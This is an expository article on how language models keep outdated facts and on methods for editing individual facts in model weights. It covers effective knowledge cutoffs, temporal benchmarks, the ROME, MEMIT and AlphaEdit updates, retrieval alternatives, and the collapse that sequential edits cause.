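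The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that models most often chose a wrong label because they relied on old studies. For example, when asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of a dangerous bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review strongly supported a change in practice, but the 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and recommended more large trials.

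### Why a stated cutoff misleads

Mistral 24B came out in January 2025, so it was citing a review more than ten years old, which its knowledge cutoff can't explain. A cutoff also can't explain the gradual decline in accuracy that Guan and colleagues found for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline for newer reviews, beginning years before the models' training data ended.

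A likely cause, suggested by Guan and colleagues, is that older text on a subject outnumbers newer text in the training data. OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can check this. Vladika and colleagues searched that data for the title of every review in their set and found that older reviews appeared more often.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect directly. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it:

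perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated the average perplexity for each month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

RedPajama, an openly documented model, was trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from older versions. Most of these came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newest releases still contain many old copies. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

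Another model, Pythia, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia copy. Its developers had included that copy three times. When they trained a version of Pythia on data without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier. So the effective cutoff depends on the balance between old and new copies as well as the date of the newest one.

Newer models show the same gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the Wikipedia measure to five OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models whose training data ended in December 2023, and found effective cutoffs 37 to 63 months earlier. The paper also tested a measure based on grammar, which gives a model the words "In 2022 there", and the same with other years, and takes the first year for which the model rates "is" or "will" more likely than "was". Across 13 models, this year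 differed from the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia measure. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the grammar measure gave 2023 and the Wikipedia measure gave October 2018. Both can be right, because a model can learn the current year from its newest text and still match an old version of an article that appeared many times in its training data.

Neither measure tests whether a model's answers are correct. A model could be more familiar with the wording of a 2019 article and still name the prime minister of 2023. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did test answers, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It scored them from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which the scores suddenly dropped. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 for events until late 2024 and then fell sharply, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024.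 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff was January 2025, so its answers were noticeably weaker for the last two years before the cutoff.

Grok-4's sharp drop is consistent with the gradual decline for guidelines because the two kinds of question are different. No one could have written about a news event before it happened, so the training data has no older answer that a model could give instead. When a guideline is revised, the training data can still contain its earlier versions and what was written about them. Cheng and colleagues also found that models' effective cutoffs for *New York Times* articles, which are rarely rewritten, matched the end of the models' web data.

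A stated cutoff can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), models sometimes have information from a few months after their stated cutoff, for example because developers collected data on users' preferences after that date. Asking the model for its cutoff is also unreliable. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4, it gave November 2023, which was a year too early. An operator who wants to know how current a model is on a subject has to test it on that subject.

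### Models that have the new fact but give the old answer

A model that has learned about a change may still give an outdated answer. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, wrote questions from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. They adjusted the correct answers to each model's cutoff, so that no model lost marks for missing later news. The 12 models got 53% to 76% of the questions right in multiple choice, but only 12% to 51% when they had to answer in their own words. In 32% to 45% of cases, a model gave an outdated answer in its own words and then picked the current one from a list. Some of these picks must have been lucky guesses, but the gap is large. TempoMed-Bench and *Facts Fade Fast* both use multiple choice, so they probably make models look more up to date than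 users would find them.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed thousands of addresses. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various places belong to. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models gave the new province at least half the time, which shows they had learned of it. But when the question gave an old address and no date, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Adding "as of" and a recent month brought six models to 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, worked much less well. Without step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases.

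Some of these answers are not clearly wrong, since someone who uses an old address may want the old province. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually put the new province first in response to these questions, so they seem to have been matching the old or new names in the question. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

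TempoMed-Bench names the guideline and its year in every question, a strong hint that a patient asking about rectal cancer is unlikely to give. GPT-5's 15.1% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often it lacks the new recommendation or confuses it with the old one. Patients may get outdated answers more often than that.

### Using the tests for surveillance

These tests are useful to an operator mainly because they take little work to repeat. Once the questions exist, anyone can put them to each new version of a model and see which changes it has missed. The outdated option is especially useful because it shows which superseded statement the model still gives.

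But the tests cover only changes that somebody has turned into a question. Guan and colleagues needed the full text of both guidelines, which ruled out many of their guideline histories. They also told the model to skip cases where the old guideline gave no specific advice but the new one did, so a tested model could miss an entirely new recommendation without losing marks.

The benchmarks also miss most changes in the strength of advice. The instructions for TempoMed-Bench exclude minor updates, and its checking model gives only half marks to a change that affects just the strength or wording of a recommendation. A move from "we suggest" to "we recommend" could therefore easily be missing from the questions. The labelling instructions in *Facts Fade Fast* said to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the certainty was low or moderate. Under that rule, the 2023 review in the probiotics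 question could arguably still count as "supported", which would make Mistral's answer current.

Most of the tests also leave out facts that have stayed the same. A model that always picked the newer-sounding option would do well on TempoMed-Bench, because every question in it is about a change. Phan and Nguyen included places that the reform had not affected, and found that adding a date to the question led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place some of them in a neighbouring province. Their accuracy on the unchanged places fell by about 20 points. An operator who tested only the changed places would have seen accuracy improve and missed this drop.

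Machine-written questions contain errors. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 of the questions in *Facts Fade Fast* and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. If that sample is typical, about 1,300 of the 16,501 labels are wrong. They checked and corrected every label by hand for the 512 changed questions, which matter most here. Phan and Nguyen avoided these errors by filling in fixed templates from official tables, but few subjects have official tables that list every change.

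Scores on small tests can also vary a lot when the test is repeated. Phan and Nguyen asked four models the same 80 questions three times, and the scores varied by up to 10 points.

Finally, the answer keys go out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* asks for the current state of the evidence, but its key stops in January 2024, so a model that has learned the conclusion of a 2025 review can be marked wrong for a correct answer. In Vietnam, three provinces became centrally run cities in 2026, which made four of Phan and Nguyen's answers correct only for the original date. TempoMed-Bench partly avoids this problem by naming the year, since what a 2024 guideline recommended does not change. However, its "current" option becomes a historical one when the next guideline comes out.

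Somebody therefore has to keep the test questions current too, and a living guideline panel is well placed to do it. When the panel changes a recommendation, its members know which words changed and why, including changes in its strength that the automated methods filter out. They could replace the old test question with a new one the same day.

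## Editing single facts in a model's weights

When a model still gives a superseded answer to a test question, the operator can try to edit that one fact. The algorithm that makes the change, called an editor, must find the weights that supply the fact and alter them with as little effect on other answers as possible.

### Finding where a fact comes from

A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers add to that vector one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

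In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to find which parts of a model supply facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, the Space Needle, which made "Seattle" a less likely answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector to its original value, to see which brought the answer back.

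Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward parts at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They treat such a layer as a key-value memory. Its first matrix turns the subject's vector into a key, k, and its second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk. The layer adds this value to the token's vector, and later layers use the value to predict "Seattle". Methods that find the right layer and then change W are called locate-then-edit methods.

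### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W so that one key produces a new value. To get k, it averages the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To get v, it searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new object when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also tries to keep the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" the same, so that a tower remains a tower after the edit moves it to another city. The update is then:

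W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the layer's second matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k is the subject's key, and v is the value that it should produce.
- Wk is the value that the key produces now, so v − Wk is the gap that the edit has to close.
- C summarises the keys of other facts. It is the sum of qqᵀ over those keys q, and in practice ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
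- The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. This makes (C⁻¹k)ᵀk a single number and L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ a matrix of the same shape as W.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edited key always produces the new value. For any other key q, the output moves by a share of the same gap:

W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

As an example, let each vector have two numbers, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1, 0), and the new value is v = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer produces Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1). Since (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1, L is also (−1, 1). The update adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to W, so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

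The edit succeeds, because the key (1, 0) now produces (0, 1). The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6) used to produce (0.8, 0.6) and now produces (0, 1.4). This key points mostly in the same direction as the edited key, so it receives 80% of the change. If the two keys stood for two similar countries, an edit to the first country's prime minister would also disturb the model's answers about the second.

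To measure such spillover, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They used false statements because a model cannot already have learned them. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it rated the true answer as more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. The model had made that error before the edit, so the test counts it as a success because the edit left it unchanged.

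### Many facts at once

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands together. It does not insist that each new key produce exactly its new value, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W. The columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the gaps to close, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the edited key's output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the similar key's output to (0.4, 1.0). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so no single matrix has to change much.

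Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact statements at once into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which took about seven and a half hours. The edited model rated the inserted answer as more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that had not been edited, it preferred the correct answer 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. With ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, all three scores ended at about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two options.

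*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in protecting old facts. It starts with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions those keys hardly use, which form the null space of the stored keys. A projection matrix P then removes every other direction from the change Δ to the weights W. If K₀ holds the stored keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the stored facts keep their values. A further term protects the facts that earlier edits inserted.

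The table shows three updates applied to the example. The identity matrix is what C would be if the layer stored just two facts, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the fourth column, nine more facts have the key (0.8, 0.6). The last column leaves out a term that AlphaEdit adds for numerical stability.

| Key | Before the edit | ROME, C = identity | ROME, nine more facts at (0.8, 0.6) | AlphaEdit, protecting (0.8, 0.6) |
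| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) | (1.33, −0.33) |

C and P both reduce the damage to the popular key by shifting the change onto the key (0, 1), which the plain update did not affect. If AlphaEdit also had to protect (0, 1), it would have no direction left in which to make the edit. Real layers have thousands of directions, which leaves much more room, but still a finite amount.

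After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the model rated the new object as more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, against 65.7% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got 99.3% for AlphaEdit. In both studies, the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to under 70%, even though AlphaEdit is supposed to guarantee that stored facts survive. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because Fang and colleagues treat directions that the keys use slightly as unused. It also assumes that the editor has found the right key. Suresh and Hariharan got uneven results on newer model families, which they attribute partly to differences in how those models' matrices are arranged. The protection also weakened after about 5,000 edits.

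### Storing edits outside the original weights

Some editors leave the original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes GRACE, which attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, a radius around it and a replacement value. If the vector that reaches the layer falls within the radius of a key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise, the original model answers. An operator can detach the codebook and inspect it entry by entry, which is not possible with ordinary weights.

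The radius is hard to choose. If it is small, each entry covers few rewordings of its question, and the codebook grows. In one test with a small starting radius, 60% of the questions held back for testing fell within some key's radius, but the codebook needed 547 entries. If the radius is large, each entry covers more questions, some of which may be unrelated to the edit.

*WISE* (2024) keeps edits in a side memory, which starts as a copy of one feed-forward layer. For each question, a routing step uses the layer's activity to choose between the original layer and the edited copy. WISE divides the side memory into random parts, trains different edits into different parts and then merges the parts, so that edits are less likely to overwrite one another.

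### How editors do on ordinary questions

Most of the scores so far come from tests that compare two answers the tester wrote in advance, whereas a user asks a question and reads whatever the model writes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE, FT-M (a restricted form of fine-tuning) and MEND (in which a second network predicts the weight changes).

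The researchers edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. In the main experiment, they restored the original model after every edit so that edits could not interfere with one another. Reliability averaged about 96% under the usual test. Under ordinary question answering, it was 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 38.9% across all three models. The table shows percentages averaged across the models, calculated from the published results. MEND has no Llama-3-8b result because it does not work with that model.

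| Editor | Usual test, single edits | Ordinary questions, single edits | Ordinary questions, after 1,000 edits in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 57.8 | 40.5 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.9 | 61.0 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 91.5 | 58.8 | 0.1 |
| GRACE | 99.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 96.2 | 12.0 | 10.9 |

The questions in QAEdit are not much harder than those in older sets. Averages also fell on two other common sets, from about 96% to 56% on CounterFact and 44% on ZsRE. Most of the fall therefore comes from how researchers score the answers, and Yang and colleagues identified four differences in scoring.

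The usual test of an edit differs from ordinary question answering in four ways. First, it repeats the exact question used for the edit, while ordinary question answering puts instructions before the question. Second, it uses teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester supplies "Wilhelm" whatever the model predicted for the first word, then asks for the next word, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. Third, it ignores anything the model would have added beyond the length of the correct answer. Fourth, it gives partial credit for each matching token, whereas the ordinary test has another language model judge the whole answer right or wrong.

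Yang and colleagues varied these conditions on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. Each row of this table adds one change to those in the rows above it. The figures are reliability percentages.

| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
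| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cutting to the right length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over, which is less serious because the user can still read the correct answer. GRACE's problem is instead that a few lines of instructions change the vector that reaches its codebook, so the stored key often no longer matches.

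The scoring method can change which editor ranks first. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. MEMIT ranked first of four methods on CounterFact, with 86.6%, when the test was whether the new object was more probable than the old one. When the model had to write its answer, MEMIT scored 46.2% and fell behind two methods that put the new facts into the prompt. That 46.2% may be too high, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in it. In one case, a model was asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It described his career in parliament, then mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the answer was marked correct because it contained "Rome".

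An operator who keeps a model current must also make edits one after another as facts change. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 single edits in a row, average reliability on ordinary questions fell to 9.3%. Excluding FT-M, the other five editors averaged about 3%. GRACE left every answer to the unrelated test questions unchanged, but it hardly changed the answers it was meant to change.

These results seem to conflict with AlphaEdit's 98.9% after 2,000 edits. But in *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit on QAEdit after 1,000 edits and got 18.2% on Llama-3-8B and 0% on Qwen2.5-7B. They used ordinary question answering and made the edits one by one, which changed the weights 1,000 times, whereas Fang and colleagues made theirs in batches of 100, which changed the weights only 20 times.

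### Why an edit doesn't reach related facts

If a developer uses ROME to replace Adler with Brandt as a country's prime minister, the edit changes the value that the layer produces for the country's key. The question "What office does Brandt hold?" produces Brandt's key instead, which the edit did not target. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs its own edit, and MEMIT has the same limit.

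Questions with an intermediate step are harder still. To name the prime minister's party, the model has to get from the country to Brandt and from Brandt to the party. ROME chooses the vector v only to make the model produce Brandt's name after a particular prompt, so v may not also lead the model to Brandt's party. Some questions depend on two edits at once. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company's debt ratio, which a model can work out only if it has learned both the new total assets and the new total liabilities. The paper also points out that WikiBigEdit, a large benchmark of changes in Wikipedia, tests portability for only 3.6% of its facts.

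Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, measured the problem on Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers. Their FictBio dataset contains realistic changes, such as a new company head or government minister, with invented people in the new roles. When the model had to answer immediately, AlphaEdit's reliability was 96.5%, but the model correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions that depended on an edited fact. An edited model could fail the question about the Korean obesity guideline in the same way.

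### Reasoning back to the old answer

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, edited models did worse when they reasoned before answering, although reasoning might be expected to help by letting a model recall the new fact and then apply it. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, AlphaEdit's reliability on FictBio fell from 96.5% to 17.5%, and MEMIT's from 91.2% to 9.6%. Portability, already very low, fell from 4.3% to 3.6% for AlphaEdit and from 3.6% to 1.4% for MEMIT.

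This probably happens because an edit changes one association while the rest of the weights still support the old fact. A model that answers immediately may need only the edited association, but one that reasons first writes several sentences about the subject, and each can bring up older associations that contradict the edit. Gao and colleagues describe an edit that changed the spouse of Harry Kendall Thaw, an American born in the nineteenth century, to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. The model first recalled the new spouse, then called this information "fictional" in its reasoning and returned to what it had learned in training.

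That edit was absurd, and a model that rejects it is in one sense working well. But the locate-then-edit methods did just as badly on FictBio's changes, which are plausible, as real updates tend to be. A real update also contradicts older training text. The model has learned about the previous prime minister from many documents and about the new one from a single edit.

### Training a model to use the new fact

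Li and colleagues' method, EtCon, edits the model first and then consolidates the edit. In the first stage, it fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers on the model's own reasoning about the question, with the new answer replacing the old one at the end. To limit side effects, it stops raising a token's probability once that probability passes a set multiple of its value before the edit (1.6 in their preferred setting). In the second stage, the model writes several complete answers to each question whose answer was edited. A scoring rule rewards answers that are correct, in the right format, free of extra material and consistent with their own reasoning. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

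After 1,000 edits in a row, EtCon's reliability on ordinary QAEdit questions was 75.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 70.7% on Llama-3-8B. The best competing methods scored 14.6% and 34.1%. On reworded questions, EtCon scored about 63% on both models. Scores on unrelated questions fell from 36.2% to 32.3% on Qwen and from 44.3% to 33.6% on Llama, so Llama lost about a quarter of its correct answers there.

Most of the reliability comes from the second stage, consolidation. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B had a reliability of 3.3% after the first stage alone and 67.1% after both. When Li and colleagues left consistency out of the scoring rule, reliability fell to 51.6%, and the model often gave the right answer and then contradicted it. Consolidation also helped other editors. It raised AlphaEdit's reliability from 18.7% to 50.4% on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE questions, but it could not restore the Qwen model that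 AlphaEdit had already reduced to 0%.

EtCon improves portability less. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69.1% of two-step questions correctly with the old facts, but only 24.2% after the edits. EtCon's reliability also declines as edits accumulate, from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000 on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE.

Gao and colleagues designed their method to improve portability. They put each new fact into a short background story that explains how the change came about and whom it involves. The model then writes questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, one question might be "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?" One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its input. A second copy, the student, usually doesn't receive the story and is trained with LoRA to match the teacher's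 answers.

The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned before answering. MQuAKE-CF is an older dataset of false and often implausible facts.

| Method | FictBio reliability | FictBio portability | MQuAKE-CF portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 5.3 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 9.6 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 27.1 |
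| Stories, direct questions, answers only | 98.2 | 92.0 | 41.8 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2 | 94.4 | 43.6 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers with reasoning | 100.0 | 89.8 | 83.0 |

For realistic changes, the multi-step questions add little to the score in the third column, and even ordinary fine-tuning does far better than the locate-then-edit methods. The multi-step questions help more when an answer depends on two or three new facts, raising the score from 84.4% to 99.0%. For implausible changes, the student also has to learn from the teacher's written reasoning, or it tends to go back to the old fact.

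The story also matters. When the researchers gave the teacher a bare statement instead, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was accepting the user's fact even though it conflicted with the real world. A student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

This is encouraging for medical advice, which fits badly into the subject-relation-object triples that most editors require. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoEdit* that such triples hold one fact at a time and lose the relationships between facts. The 2025 advice on watch-and-wait, for example, comes with conditions and a reason. A guideline panel already writes these down when it updates a recommendation, and a developer could use that text as the background story.

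Both methods are further training, though their developers call them editing, and they need more computing per fact than a single matrix update. The story method also has side effects. On MQuAKE-CF, the version with written reasoning lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 96.5% to 87.1%. Gao and colleagues also found that their models sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong, and they have not solved the problem of updates that conflict over time. A model that has learned about Brandt in this way may therefore name Brandt even when someone asks who was prime minister last year.

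## What repeated edits do to the rest of the model

When an operator edits the same model hundreds or thousands of times, the changes to the weights add up, and eventually the model can become unable to answer any question.

### How soon edited models fail

Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, one fact at a time, using questions from ZsRE. The model answered in its own words, and a second language model judged the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table shows the percentage reliability as the edits accumulated.

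| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT failed suddenly. After 500 edits, most were still in place, but by 1,000 none were left. Editing one fact at a time puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for large batches, but facts in the world don't change in large batches.

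The damage extends well beyond the edited facts. Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and zero after 100. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, it scored 53.1%. However, AlphaEdit's success depends heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, its reliability fell to about zero over a full sequence of edits.

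Somewhat larger models did no better. On Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, ROME's reliability was 68.5% for single edits but 0.1% after the full sequence.

### Comparison with a store of text

Ren and colleagues compared the editors with a simple form of retrieval called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). SCR stores each new fact as text, searches for the entries closest to the question, filters them and adds what remains to the model's input. The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the ZsRE edits (more than 1,000).

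| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME and MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Locality here means the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. It was only 14.3% before editing and fell to 8.4% after the AlphaEdit edits, so the model lost about four in ten of its correct answers. The loss is clearer on ELKEN, a dataset of events such as the founding of a company, because the unedited model answered 56.7% of the unrelated questions correctly. After the AlphaEdit edits, it answered 20.0% correctly. AlphaEdit's portability of 8.6% is higher than the unedited model's, though still far below SCR's.

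Ren and colleagues also measured locality in the stricter sense, as the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same word for word. This share was 100% for GRACE, 67% for WISE, only 46% for SCR and 1.3% for AlphaEdit. GRACE and WISE hardly disturb the model, but the model learned almost nothing with WISE, and with GRACE it did not give the new answers when questions were reworded.

SCR did not perform best in every comparison. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, its reliability was 49.3%, well below ROME's. It was also slower to answer, taking 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 stored facts, compared with 0.83 for a model edited with AlphaEdit. However, each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds, while storing a sentence takes almost no time. The test was also easier than real use would be, because SCR's store contained only the new facts, and an operator's document collection would also contain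 old and conflicting documents.

### Why small edits might do wide damage

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. As a model processes different texts, the vector at a given layer varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. They recorded these vectors for n = 100,000 texts and calculated a singular value, s, for each direction. The normal size of the signal along a direction is s/√n. If an edit shifts the vector by an amount c along that direction, the shift relative to the normal signal is:

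R = |c| / (s/√n) = √n × |c| / s

At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 537.5 and the smallest was 0.00000716. Dividing each by √100,000, or about 316, gives a normal signal of about 1.7 along the strongest direction and 0.000000023 along the weakest. If an edit shifts the vector by 0.001 along both, R is about 0.0006 for the strongest direction, a negligible change, and about 44,000 for the weakest.

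Repeated edits can make this worse. If every edit pushes the same way, the shifts add up and R grows in proportion to the number of edits, T:

R after T edits ≈ T × R after one edit

In the worst case, 1,000 such edits would shift even the strongest direction in the example by 0.59 times its normal signal. If the edits pushed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and R would grow roughly with √T, so after 1,000 edits it would be about 32 times as large as after one.

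The theory, which Ren and colleagues call a falsifiable hypothesis, rests on three assumptions: some directions carry extremely weak signals, each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and these directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. The third assumption fails over long sequences of edits because the weak directions soon change, so the researchers expect the real damage to be worse than the formula predicts.

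The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the damage. With ROME and MEMIT, reliability fell as R rose, with strong correlations (−0.86 and −0.96), but anything that grows with each edit would show the same pattern. The direct measurements are also odd. A single edit shifted the vector at layer 20 by an average of 2.71 whether it was made with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, even though these methods change the weights differently. This suggests that the measurement reflects something other than the edits.

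### Protecting the strongest directions

A large R does not necessarily affect the model's answers. In the example, the weakest signal grew to 44,000 times its normal size but was still only about 0.001. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which directions matter and found that it is the strong ones.

They worked with the weights of Llama-3-8B instead of its internal vectors. A weight matrix W is a sum of simple parts:

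W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along one direction, v, multiplies it by a strength, σ, and adds the result to the output along another direction, u. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They then added random noise of a fixed size to different groups of directions, and performance fell sharply for the strong directions but changed little for the weak ones.

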